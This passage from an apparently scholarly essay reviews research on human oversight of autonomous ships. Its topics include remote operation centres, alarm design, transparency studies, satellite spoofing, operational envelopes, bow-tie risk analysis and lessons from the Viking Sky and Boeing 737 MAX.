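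Designers can replace much of what is lost, and in some respects improve on it. Zhang and colleagues list day and night cameras, laser ranging, sound detectors, weather instruments, and small drones that scan the water ahead of the ship. A night camera may well pick out a kayak that an officer would miss. But all this material is difficult to combine into something an operator can take in.

The most literal way to monitor a ship from shore would be to reproduce its bridge there. Porathe (2014) considered this in *Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* for MUNIN, a European project on uncrewed merchant ships. Cameras would stream the view from the wheelhouse windows, and a hydraulic platform would reproduce the ship's motion. Each ship would keep its own watch team, so remote work would differ little from work at sea. But the link would have to carry very large amounts of data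 securely and with little delay, and someone would have to pay for the satellite connection. MUNIN used part of this design in an emergency "situation room" and otherwise gave its operators charts, timelines and a dashboard.

Moving only the instruments ashore is cheaper but does not work well. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, Man and colleagues (2018) based a remote control station on a complete ship's bridge system, which six people used to supervise simulated cargo ships. According to *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, a review of eight maritime studies by Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025), the unadapted charts, radar and video reduced the participants' situation awareness and slowed their decisions. The participants also had trouble verifying what the instruments showed. A simulator study of six people can't establish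 how common these problems would be, but it does show that equipment that has worked well at sea may need redesigning before anyone relies on it ashore.

### Long quiet periods

Bainbridge's warning about vigilance is especially relevant to ocean crossings, where there may be nothing to see for days. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested this problem over a shorter period. Their 32 participants, a mix of navigators and gamers, watched a simulated operation for 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. The longer wait affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. The number of ships and the time available mattered more.

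This is mildly reassuring, although half an hour is about when attention began to fail in the older laboratory studies, and a working shift is many times longer. Participants in an experiment also know that something will happen, whereas an operator who has worked dozens of uneventful night shifts has good reason to expect another.

Too little work may harm operators' performance as much as too much. Saghafian and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which one operator managed two vessels. Operators performed best at a moderate workload. Time of day significantly affected their performance, while task difficulty made little difference. Experienced operators reported a lower workload but took longer, which the researchers interpreted as caution.

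Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, proposes addressing the problem through the roster. A shift would mix port entries and narrow passages with open sea, and each period would have an "operator readiness level" that sets the longest time the operator may take to respond. The software would use that limit to decide how early to call for help. An operator on a bridge-like watch over one ship might be ready in seconds, while one absorbed in another ship's problem probably needs minutes. Readiness levels let the system account for the operator's remaining capacity, but because they are planned in advance, they will be wrong when the operator has a fever or a second ship loses its engine.

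MUNIN's designers dealt with one such conflict more directly. Their planned timeline would warn if two ships were going to need the same operator at the same time, for example because a pilot was leaving one ship while another pilot boarded the other. It could do this only for events someone had entered in the plan.

### Eighteen alarms before breakfast

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was sailing down the Norwegian coast in a storm with 1,373 people on board. Porathe recounts that between five and nine that morning its diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. The alarms then stopped for more than four and a half hours, until 13:37. The first generator shut down at 13:45, and by 13:58 the ship had no power and was drifting towards a coast full of reefs. It came within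 about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the generators.

All of the morning's alarms may have been accurate. The oil in the sumps was too low, and waves were probably making it slosh about, so the level at the sensor dipped and recovered. Eighteen dips in four hours suggested a problem that a single dip would not have, but an operator can easily treat an alarm that clears itself as finished. In Hollnagel's terms, the delay between measurement and interpretation was most of a day. A trend line of the kind Porathe had sketched for MUNIN, with past readings on one side and a forecast on the other, might have made the pattern visible, but someone would still have had to look at it with the weather forecast in mind.

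Porathe's main criticism is that the automation stopped the engines to protect them and gave nobody the option of running them a little longer, although sheltered water was only half an hour away. Porathe wrote before investigators had published their final report, and relied on an interim report and press coverage. The criticism is reasonable but not conclusive, because the engines could have seized for lack of oil, which would also have left the ship without propulsion. It is easier to defend the narrower point that the crew needed warning of the shutdown early enough to act.

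Porathe proposes a single alarm screen for remote operation centres, the "Quickly getting into the loop display". In one example, an orange border indicates a warning that requires no manual action, and an icon shows another ship approaching on the port bow. The screen also shows the weather, the software's interpretation of the collision rules and the manoeuvre it proposes, with alternatives the operator can click to select. A shrinking pie chart shows how much time remains before the software acts on its own. The operator can see at once what will happen if nobody intervenes, which ordinary alarm lists don't show.

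To show only the critical information, the software must have interpreted the situation correctly, but it may be requesting help because it has not. Porathe acknowledges this problem, and the screen is still a sketch that has not been tested with users. A cautious version would also show some unprocessed data, such as a camera picture and the radar image, so that the operator could check the software's interpretation.

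Porathe says that the automation should never give up control of the ship to an unprepared operator. Whether preparation takes "six seconds or six minutes" depends on the situation and on what the operator was doing before. Because data links can fail, the ship also needs a safe course of action for when no operator responds. People who rarely handle a ship lose the skill, so Porathe suggests that operators normally take over by setting a heading and speed or by dragging points on the chart, with a joystick for emergencies.

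### Automation that compensates in silence

Alarms can't help with a problem that the automation is concealing. Porathe's 2014 paper retells an example from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in which an aircraft is on autopilot when one engine slowly loses power. The autopilot gradually increases its correction for the uneven thrust until it can correct no further, and the aircraft rolls into a dive. A human co-pilot doing the same job would probably have mentioned early on that the controls needed more and more correction.

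The autopilot kept the aircraft level even as its capacity to keep correcting was running out, so a captain who checked only the flight path would have found nothing wrong. A ship's autopilot can similarly hide a damaged rudder or a strengthening current. Its display should therefore show whether the ship is on course, how much rudder the autopilot is using to hold that course, and how much is left.

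MUNIN's dashboard partly did this. A circle showed whether the ship was in manual, autonomous, remote or fail-to-safe mode, and a coloured flag changed when any reading crossed a limit. A separate status screen compared the expected life of the machinery until its next service with the hours left to port, and turned yellow or red where a system had no backup. These displays cover the ship's remaining capacity better than most later designs do, but they leave out the capacity of the people, which rail researchers have tried to gauge from the workload of traffic controllers.

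When the automation's state is unclear, people tend to assume that all is well. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice without checking it. Better alarms reduce omissions only for the problems they cover, and may make operators less likely to look for others.

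### A control room for one operator

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tried to design a control room that would avoid these difficulties. They followed an international standard for human-centred design, which starts with the people who will use a system, then covers their requirements, prototypes and evaluation. Since there were no operators yet, the researchers had to infer their needs.

The researchers began with a workshop for six university staff from fields such as control engineering, interaction design and sensor technology, who identified who would have a stake in the centre and what each group needed. They then observed comparable work at the remote air traffic tower at Bodø and on an automated city bus, where they studied the "safety host" both in normal running and when the host took manual control. Unlike the tower, the bus let them study someone who spends most of the day watching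 automation drive and must occasionally take over.

The team built a 1:20 model of the room from fibreboard, plywood and cardboard and showed it to thirteen people at a second workshop, including specialists in space control rooms, automated cars and human factors. Their comments led to a more detailed model and then to a full-scale room, the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. It has a workstation for one "autonomy operator", who plans the voyage, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and reviews it afterwards. The first version connects to a simulator because the researchers wanted to repeat the same scenario under controlled conditions, which is hardly possible with real traffic.

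A strength of the process is that the researchers could trace features of the room to needs that someone had expressed. But only one of the thirteen participants was an experienced marine navigator, and that person joined remotely. The researchers wanted more seafarers, who are the most likely recruits for the job.

The team designed the new room for resilience but did not measure resilience. They did not compare its operators with operators in another room, or count how often operators noticed an unexpected problem. They write in the abstract that the work demonstrates how resilient interaction design "may lead to" safer operation, and this caution is appropriate. Others could use the room to run the missing experiments.

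### Showing what the automation sees and intends

Most experiments since then have tested transparency, which means displaying what the automation has detected, what it plans to do and sometimes why. Research in other industries supports the idea. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found 17 controlled experiments on safety-critical work. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium benefit for their speed.

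In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 navigators sixteen traffic situations on the display of a maritime system that avoids collisions and groundings. The situations had two levels of complexity, and the display had four levels of transparency. More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. It also cancelled the effect of traffic complexity on comprehension, the second level of situation awareness. But when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned. The researchers warned developers to take care with such displays where time is critical.

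Another simulator study was less encouraging. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, gave nautical students and licensed navigators several layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, but the layers did not improve awareness evenly across its three levels, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. Seeing a clear picture of a sensible plan may encourage operators to let it run, which is a problem because their job is to catch plans that aren't sensible.

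In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had psychology students steer a ship on a screen while a decision aid recommended turning left or right to avoid another vessel. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the collision rules into account. They followed its correct advice to turn left, which went against the usual rule of passing behind the other ship, 61 per cent of the time. In an earlier study, in which the aid did not take the rules into account, the figure was 48 per cent. Because both the aid and the instructions differed between the studies, the difference cannot be attributed to the explanation alone.

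The second experiment was a cleaner test, and it showed no benefit from confidence ratings. Half of the 56 students also saw a confidence rating with each of the aid's recommendations. They followed correct advice 76.2 per cent of the time, against 74.5 per cent for the others, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They passed the other ship at an average distance of 50.0 pixels, against 47.8 for the others, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Bayes factors, 0.31 and 0.34, mean that the data were about three times as likely if the ratings made no difference as if they did. When the advice was wrong, students who saw the ratings followed it more often, 60.6 per cent of the time against 51.3, but this difference could also easily be due to chance.

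The ratings may be part of the reason. The aid displayed a confidence of 65 to 69 per cent on the hardest problems, where it was wrong 41 per cent of the time, and 75 to 80 per cent on the easiest, where it was never wrong. A student who saw 67 per cent on one trial and 76 per cent on another had little reason to guess how much the two recommendations differed in reliability. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this way of showing confidence than against showing it at all. Trained navigators might also respond differently from students.

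Explanations could also tell navigators why the software chose one manoeuvre over another, which is often what they would ask. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that draws the proposed course beside an alternative and names the factor on which the proposal scores better, such as the distance at which the ships will pass. Four experienced deck officers watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each proposal. They generally liked the comparisons, but their answers suggested that reading them added to the workload and could slow a reaction. One officer ignored the text in a simple encounter because the drawn course was enough, while another thought the text could save time when several ships were involved.

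In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four participants declined the software's proposal. They wanted to call the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. No explanation of the software's reasoning would have satisfied them, because the software could not take their option into account. The study had four participants and no comparison group working without explanations, so it can't show whether the display improved decisions. It does suggest offering explanations on request and always displaying plain information about courses and intentions.

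Lynch's thesis addresses the same design problem through interviews, an analysis of a drone accident, observation of teams and a systematic method for predicting errors in a remote control centre. Before a centre is built, these methods are good at showing where an operator could go wrong. They don't estimate how much a particular display would help, so they can only complement the experiments.

### When every display looks normal

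Suppose the fjord ship is heading north at night, at ten knots, when someone on shore starts transmitting a fake satellite navigation signal. Engineers call this spoofing, unlike jamming, which drowns out the real signal and usually sets off an alarm. The false position matches the true one at first, then moves east by ten metres a minute. The software calculates that the ship is drifting off its track and steers about two degrees to the west, as it would to correct for a weak current. After twenty minutes the ship is 200 metres west of its track and close to a shoal, but the chart still shows it on its track and the dashboard is green.

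Maritime analysts suspected that disrupted satellite navigation had contributed to the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* near Jeddah in May 2025, when interference was widespread in the Red Sea. Porathe notes that automatic systems for avoiding the seabed depend on reliable satellite positioning. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 seafarers, from students to captains, and found that their worries about an AI assistant included spoofing, jamming and faulty sensors.

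Vigilance does not help the fjord operator, because the chart would show the ship on its track however long the operator watched. A transparent display would not help either. It would correctly show that the software is steering west to correct an eastward drift, and the operator would understand the reasoning. The transparency studies offer little guidance here because they mostly concern how people judge a decision, not how they judge the data behind it. Jose and colleagues assumed that the software had the exact positions of other vessels, and they left out the risk of grounding. In the survey by Jirak and colleagues, the assistant's advice was always right.

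The operator needs evidence that does not come from satellites. Radar measures the distance to the shore directly, so a radar image laid over the chart would show the coastline 200 metres out of place. A camera can take a bearing on a lighthouse, and an echo sounder can compare the depth with the charted one. Software could run these comparisons continuously and sound an alarm when the sources disagree. Designers would have to set the alarm limit carefully, since small mismatches are common and an alarm that sounds every night will soon be dismissed, like the eighteen on *Viking Sky*. They must also check that their sources are independent, since other ships' broadcast positions, for example, usually come from satellites as well.

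People on board can also miss a sensor failure. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the receiver had switched to estimating the position from heading and speed, with only a small sign on its display. The officers had windows and radar, but when a buoy appeared on the radar roughly where they expected one, they mistook it for the right buoy. A remote operator who glances at a camera picture to confirm a position may make the same mistake. In a survey by Westin and Lundberg, which Saghafian and colleagues also review, 69 Swedish pilots had trouble detecting sensor errors in a tool they used often.

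A check works better if the person making it does not already have the answer on the screen. The operator could, for instance, measure the distance to a headland on radar and only then compare it with the chart. Doing this every few minutes for every ship would take up the attention that automation was supposed to free, so the centre has to decide when a check is worthwhile. It is worthwhile near a shoal, for example, or on the day after ships in the area have reported interference, when the fjord ship has lost a safeguard even though all its equipment still works.

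## Anticipating trouble before it happens

Anticipation means considering what may change beyond the present operation, before any signal of it has appeared. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, describes it as the ability to address "the potential", meaning events, conditions and changes that could help or harm the organisation's work. For example, a planner who suspects that satellite navigation will be unreliable near a shoal can schedule extra radar checks before the ship leaves the quay.

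Monitoring requires something that people can already observe. An operator who sees on radar that a ferry will cross ahead in six minutes is monitoring, even though the crossing is still to come. A planner who hears that the county may put a second ferry on the route next spring, and asks how that would affect the ship's timetable, is anticipating. Anticipation means being ready for several outcomes, most of which will never happen, so the planner doesn't have to predict whether the second ferry will arrive.

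Hollnagel argues that an organisation must anticipate changes in demands, resources and opportunities, as well as ordinary hazards such as fire, engine failure and a lost data link. Such changes may matter even if nothing breaks. At the fjord company, a customer may ask for night deliveries, or the only operator who knows the older ship may retire. Ron Westrum and Anthony Adamski call what planners need here "requisite imagination". Kitchen Soap, a blog on running large computer systems, explains this as the ability to explore how things could fail or succeed.

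Hollnagel suggests asking an organisation what model of the future it uses, how many years ahead it looks and how it decides whether an investment in the future is worth the cost. The last question is the hardest because the return may be an accident that never happens. According to research by Woods and colleagues, cited in *Are Safe and Resilient Systems less Effective and Productive?* (Stene and Fjørtoft, 2020), short-term economic goals tend to take priority because companies have fewer leading indicators than lagging ones. Hollnagel thought very few organisations made a serious effort to anticipate, though this was an expert's impression, not a survey result.

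### The operational envelope

Much of the work of anticipating trouble on an automated ship is defining its operational envelope. This sets out the conditions in which the ship may operate, the tasks in each part of a voyage, and whether a person or the software performs them. The idea came from the car industry, where engineers define an "operational design domain" for automated driving, such as motorways in dry weather. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, extended it to include people's tasks, which the car version left out, because most automated ships would share control between people and software.

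The envelope was also meant to make approval cheaper. Regulators were approving automated ships for particular operations in a particular area, so an owner who moved a ship to another fjord might have to start again. If the envelope used general limits, such as wave height, traffic density and depth under the keel, the owner would only have to show that conditions in the new fjord stayed within them. IMO's MASS Code has adopted the envelope but includes the geographic area in it, so moving a ship may still require a new review.

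In every situation an envelope covers, each function, such as navigation or power supply, must have exactly one assignment, to a person, the software or both together. If an assignment is missing, nobody might be responsible for steering in light fog and heavy traffic. If assignments contradict each other, the operator and the software might each leave the steering to the other.

Two times determine whether an assignment is workable. The maximum response time (TMR) is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline (TDL) is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. A takeover is safe only if TMR is less than TDL.

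To find the deadline, designers trace every sequence of events that could lead from the present situation to one the software can no longer handle. They add up the minimum durations of the steps in each sequence, and the shortest total is the deadline. If several functions are running, the earliest deadline applies to the whole ship. A ship that can navigate unaided for an hour but has ten minutes of battery power left therefore has a deadline of ten minutes.

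This calculation doesn't work when the software might not find a solution, as at the sailing race, because nobody can predict when it will need help. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, propose two remedies. Designers can give the software a fixed time to find a solution before it alerts the operator, or they can make the operator responsible from the start. The result is "constrained autonomy", which limits what the software does alone in return for a known deadline.

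If the ship leaves its envelope, or the operator doesn't respond in time, the software puts the ship into a fallback state that designers chose in advance. Rødseth and colleagues prefer the term "minimum risk condition", since a ship with a stopped engine may not be safe. IMO distinguishes a fallback state from a degraded state, in which one system is outside its own limits but the ship can continue within its envelope, for example after losing one of two radars. If a fallback state isn't enough, the company must activate a contingency plan.

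### From open sea to berth

Rødseth and colleagues tried the method on a voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. They divided the round trip into twenty legs and port operations, ten each way, and grouped these into six general types of situation, such as sheltered transit. They needed only eight assignments to cover navigation, cargo handling and energy production.

A shorter trip by the fjord ship shows what an envelope might contain. The times in the table are illustrative figures from Fjørtoft and Holte's *How to facilitate resilient operations when advances in automation continue to lead*, a presentation for the Norwegian research project MARMAN. The other details are hypothetical.

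| Part of the voyage | Main limits | Who navigates | Maximum response time | Response deadline | Fallback state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Waves under two metres, little traffic | Software, with an operator on call and possibly asleep | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | Slow down and head into the waves |
| Sheltered fjord | Normal traffic, good visibility | Software, with an operator busy on other work in the control room | 120 seconds | 200 seconds | Stop and hold position |
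| Port approach | Dense traffic, strong data link | Operator, assisted by software | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | Stop clear of the fairway |
| Berthing | Daylight, light wind | Operator | Already in control | Already in control | Back away from the quay |

The ship crosses the open sea while the operator rests. The operator has to be back in the control room before the ship enters the fjord, because a ten-minute response would no longer be fast enough there. As the ship nears port and traffic builds up, the software alerts the operator to take over and keeps steering in the meantime. The operator responds after 80 seconds, checks the traffic and brings the ship in. If the operator had not responded by the deadline, the ship would have stopped.

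In clear weather, the ship detects a small boat two nautical miles ahead. The two are closing at 20 knots, so they would meet in 360 seconds. The ship must begin its emergency stop 150 seconds before that, which leaves the operator 210 seconds. If fog settles on the fjord, the ship detects the boat at only 1.25 miles, so they would meet in 225 seconds and the operator has 75. An operator who needs 120 seconds will be too late, even though the ship and its software are working as well as before.

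If the ship slows from ten knots to five, the closing speed falls to 15 knots and the two will meet in 300 seconds. The ship also stops sooner from the lower speed, say in 75 seconds, so the operator has 225 seconds. A designer who had done this calculation could include a speed for fog in the envelope, and a planner who saw fog in the forecast could allow for a later arrival.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth describe their response times as indicative and base them on experience from conventional shipping. They allow up to ten minutes for an operator who may be asleep, while Rødseth and colleagues suggest about twenty minutes for mustering a sleeping crew. If twenty minutes is right, the open-sea arrangement in the table is unsafe, because its deadline is twelve minutes. The table's figures also hold only if no other ship needs the same operator at the same time.

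### Four levels of planning and a bow-tie

*Assessment of Resilience in a Maritime Autonomous Transport System* (Mørkrid, Fjørtoft and colleagues, 2024) makes the envelope part of a wider framework that draws on MARMAN and the European projects AEGIS and AUTOSHIP. The framework combines planning at four levels with a diagram of threats and consequences, and uses standard software-engineering diagrams to show who does what.

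Strategic planning covers one to five years ahead, tactical planning two weeks to a year, and operational planning the next two weeks. Executional planning happens in real time, and software may do it. For fog, strategic planners might pay for radar along the fairway. Tactical planners could train the operators in poor visibility before autumn, and operational planners could move a crossing to the afternoon. At the executional level, the software slows the ship as the fog closes in.

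If nobody plans the training, the operator will have to make up for the missing training during the voyage. Mørkrid and colleagues therefore want companies to identify at the tactical level any operator who lacks the skills for a particular ship. MARMAN's method of integrated planning came from the offshore oil industry, which wanted to stop departments from planning in isolation. In *Successful autonomous transport*, Stene, Fjørtoft and Ramstad (2023) associate the strategic and tactical levels with work-as-imagined and the operational level with work-as-done. The division is too neat, since even a short-term voyage plan is imagined, but they are right that long-term planners need to hear from the people who carry out their plans.

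A bow-tie diagram, named for its shape, shows threats on the left, an unwanted "top event" in the middle and the event's possible consequences fanning out on the right. Preventive barriers stand between the threats and the top event, and reactive barriers between the top event and the consequences.

Mørkrid and colleagues apply it to a container terminal served by three uncrewed feeder ships, all under one operator in a remote operation centre. An automated crane on shore unloads the containers, and a driverless vehicle takes them to a larger ship with a crew on board. That ship loads them with its own automated crane, under the crew's supervision, while staff in a port control centre monitor the terminal. One of the threats is a language problem among the people involved, which can be followed through the six steps:

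1. Choose the kind of harm to study. Here it is harm to people, and the worst case is loss of life.
2. Identify a top event. The operators in the control centres are unable to handle a critical situation.
3. Identify threats that could cause it, usually in a workshop. A terminal worker and a remote operator misunderstand each other.
4. Add preventive barriers. The company puts up emergency posters and information screens that everyone can understand, and trains workers and operators.
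5. Add reactive barriers. The operators contact everyone involved through agreed procedures, call for outside help and guide the workers through the emergency.
6. Describe the consequences if the barriers fail. A worker is injured or killed.

Mørkrid and colleagues intend the reactive barriers in step five for many kinds of incident. Two of them, contacting people and guiding workers, depend on talking, so the language problem that caused the top event could also stop them from working. This weakness is easy to miss in the diagram. A stop button beside the crane would still work if nobody shared a language. IMO asks for independent layers of protection and for attention to events that affect several systems at once. An analyst should therefore check which of the reactive barriers on the right-hand side of the diagram each threat would disable.

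Many of the other threats concern logistics and are likely to cause delay. For example, a container may arrive without its customs or insurance papers. Preventive barriers include shared plans and an automatic count of cargo units linked to a lock system at the quay. Including logistical threats is useful because a late container can hold a ship at the berth and disrupt the next two arrivals, which the same operator has to manage.

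Mørkrid and colleagues present the case as an example and warn that their overview of barriers is incomplete. They don't estimate how likely any threat is or test whether one person can supervise three ships. In the MUNIN project's concept, which six nautical officers helped develop, each operator monitors six ships. The number of ships per operator is therefore still an important assumption in both projects.

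Stene and colleagues start from a list of hazards by the classification society Bureau Veritas, add natural disasters, and consider what the company needs to do about each group of hazards before, during and after an event. For communication failures, they propose a map of data coverage that also shows how much bandwidth each application needs. A planner at the fjord company could use this map to see where the camera picture is likely to freeze, and avoid scheduling a takeover there.

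### Foreseeable threats and surprises

Mørkrid and colleagues define resilience as limiting the consequences of unwanted events and returning to normal service as soon as possible. This is close to what Woods (2015) calls rebound, which he distinguishes from graceful extensibility in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*. Resilience engineers are mainly concerned with surprise, but a workshop can list only the threats its participants think of.

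The operational envelope has the same limitation. IMO asks that it cover all "reasonably foreseeable" degraded states, and Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to ensure that an envelope is complete. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues' *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) proposes a shared database of technical and human hazards that companies could reuse when they seek approval for a centre, but the database could not include a hazard that no one had thought of. A different method of identifying hazards may help a little. Leveson's STPA, for example, searches for inadequate control actions instead of starting with failed parts.

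Fjørtoft and Rødseth deal with unanticipated failures by putting the ship into a fallback state. This works only if the ship can detect that it has left its envelope and has somewhere safe to stop. The spoofed ship near the shoal can't detect the problem, so IMO would classify it as being in an "unsafe state", outside the envelope but not in fallback. The ship at the sailing race does stop, but in a busy fairway, where stopping isn't safe.

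MARMAN researchers Fjørtoft and Holte repeat Woods's warning that surprise will expose the limits of any plan. But the warning has had little effect on the method, because a bow-tie can only include events that someone has named.

A defender of the framework could reply that preparing for known threats leaves operators freer to deal with unknown ones. An operator who isn't chasing missing cargo papers can give more attention to a ship that is behaving strangely. Some preparations also help with events nobody listed. A tested procedure for contacting the port, the tug company and the coastguard is as useful in a bizarre emergency as in a familiar one. Many surprises, such as the sailing race, surprise only the person on shift, and better planning would turn them into routine delays.

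This is a good reply as long as the company leaves the freed capacity unused. It may instead decide that an operator with so few problems can take on a fourth ship. Preparation would then have increased everyday productivity but left the operator with less spare capacity when something goes wrong, which is the pattern Woods warned about. Detailed preparation can also encourage people to treat an unfamiliar event as if it were the most similar one on the list. Mørkrid and colleagues offer no evidence on either point, but a company could collect some by recording how much spare time its operators have before and after it introduces new barriers.

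### The Boeing 737 MAX

Anticipation can also fail when the threat has already been identified. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, a false reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS.

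Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and they relied on the pilots to counter it. They assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column and correct the stabiliser with the electric trim switches. If the movement continued, the pilots could cut power to the trim motor, as an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser instructed. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

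The tests also made the problem look simpler than it would be in service. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading would also set off other warnings, so a crew in flight would have to deal with several problems at once instead of the single one given to the simulator pilots.

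On 29 October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake as Lion Air Flight 610 left the runway, warning of an imminent stall. The airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. After the crew retracted the flaps, an automated system called MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The captain repeatedly trimmed it back up, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had no description of it.

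Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They cut power to the trim motor and reached Jakarta safely. Their flight shows that a crew could manage the fault, but it only weakly supports Boeing's assumption, because they found the solution several minutes into the flight and with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit.

After the accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots of the checklist. That December, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its life if the software was not changed. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the change. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did cut power to the trim motor, but they were flying so fast that air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and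 the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, which included managing their speed. That may be true, but designers who rely on pilots as a barrier have to allow for crews who perform less well than the best.

In terms of the operational envelope, Boeing's maximum response time was too short because it applied to pilots facing a simpler fault. The pilots were also not a barrier independent of the threat, because the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off warnings that distracted them. A language problem at the terminal could disrupt the emergency response in a similar way.

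Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Regulators also required simulator training for pilots. The software changes are more dependable than the training because they reduce the need for pilots to respond quickly.

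A shipping company whose envelope gives operators 120 seconds to respond is making the same kind of assumption as Boeing. It could test the figure in a simulator by giving its operators a faulty sensor, all the alarms the fault would cause, and another ship that already needs their attention. It should then set the limit by the slowest operators it is willing to put on shift, not by the average.

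## Responding when events go beyond the plan

A company that simulates a sensor fault learns how its operators handle that fault, but at sea they will eventually meet a situation the simulator training did not cover and have to work out a response as it happens.

What Hollnagel calls the ability to respond covers both prepared and improvised actions. A prepared fallback is an action that designers choose in advance for a type of event, such as stopping and holding position when no operator answers. An adaptive response is a change in what people or machines do because no prepared action suits the event. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that when people who run large computer systems face a completely new failure, they have to figure out what to do on the spot and then change the system so that it works again. The fjord ship's stop at the sailing race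 was a prepared fallback. The operator's request that the tanker slow down was an adaptive response, because no procedure connected sailing races with tankers.

Improvising isn't inherently better than following the plan. In an empty fjord, the stop would have been enough, and an operator who improvised would only have added risk. Improvisation also depends on preparation. The operator could call the vessel traffic service because the company had a procedure for it, and could see that the crossing was going wrong because there was a plan to compare it with. Woods therefore wants organisations to plan and to stay ready to revise the plan. Woods thinks they get into trouble when they rely on the plan so heavily that they can no longer depart from it.

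Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) argue in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* that if an autonomous ship can't bring itself to a safe state, its engineers by definition either did not foresee the situation or misunderstood what a known hazard would lead to. The controls they designed for the remote operator may therefore be unsuitable too. "By definition" goes too far, since an owner can knowingly accept a rare hazard. But engineers do misjudge the consequences of hazards they know about, and a later power cut in San Francisco is a good example.

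### Finite capacity and helpful neighbours

In the 2018 theory of graceful extensibility, Woods assumes that resources are finite and the world changes, and from these assumptions derives ten statements about "units". A unit is anything that adapts, such as a person, a control room or a company.

A single unit can adapt only within a certain range, and the unused part of that range is its "capacity for manoeuvre". When demands use up all of this capacity, the unit is saturated. Some events will always fall outside the range, so the unit needs a way to extend it, and must start doing so before it is saturated. For example, an operator who is guiding one ship out of trouble may still have some attention to spare. If a second ship in trouble takes up the rest, the operator misses a third alarm, even one that would have taken ten seconds to deal with.

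No unit has enough range on its own, and its neighbours can add to its capacity or reduce it. A colleague at the next desk adds capacity by taking over two of the ships, while a manager who rings every five minutes for news reduces it. The colleague can help only if he or she has capacity to spare, which is unlikely if the same storm has hit the ships at both desks.

The remaining statements describe limits that apply to every unit. Performing well under normal conditions and stretching to handle abnormal ones require different kinds of capacity, and investing in one can limit the other. A centre that has cut its staff to fit the average night will look efficient until an unusual night requires more capacity. Each unit also sees events from only one position and usually misjudges how much capacity it has, so it needs to keep checking.

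Woods calls the ten statements "proto-theorems" because they still need testing. They are difficult to test mainly because capacity for manoeuvre is hard to measure. An engineer can measure a rudder's capacity by reading off how many degrees remain, and Woods (2025) cites a demonstration with automated flight controls in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. Nobody has a comparable gauge for a tired operator with three ships. Without one, an investigator can always say after an accident that the capacity must have run out, so the theory is a little too easy to fit to any case. The theory is more useful beforehand, when a manager can use it to ask who would help an overloaded operator and whether that person would be overloaded too.

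### Three ways of failing to adapt

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe three patterns of failure, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

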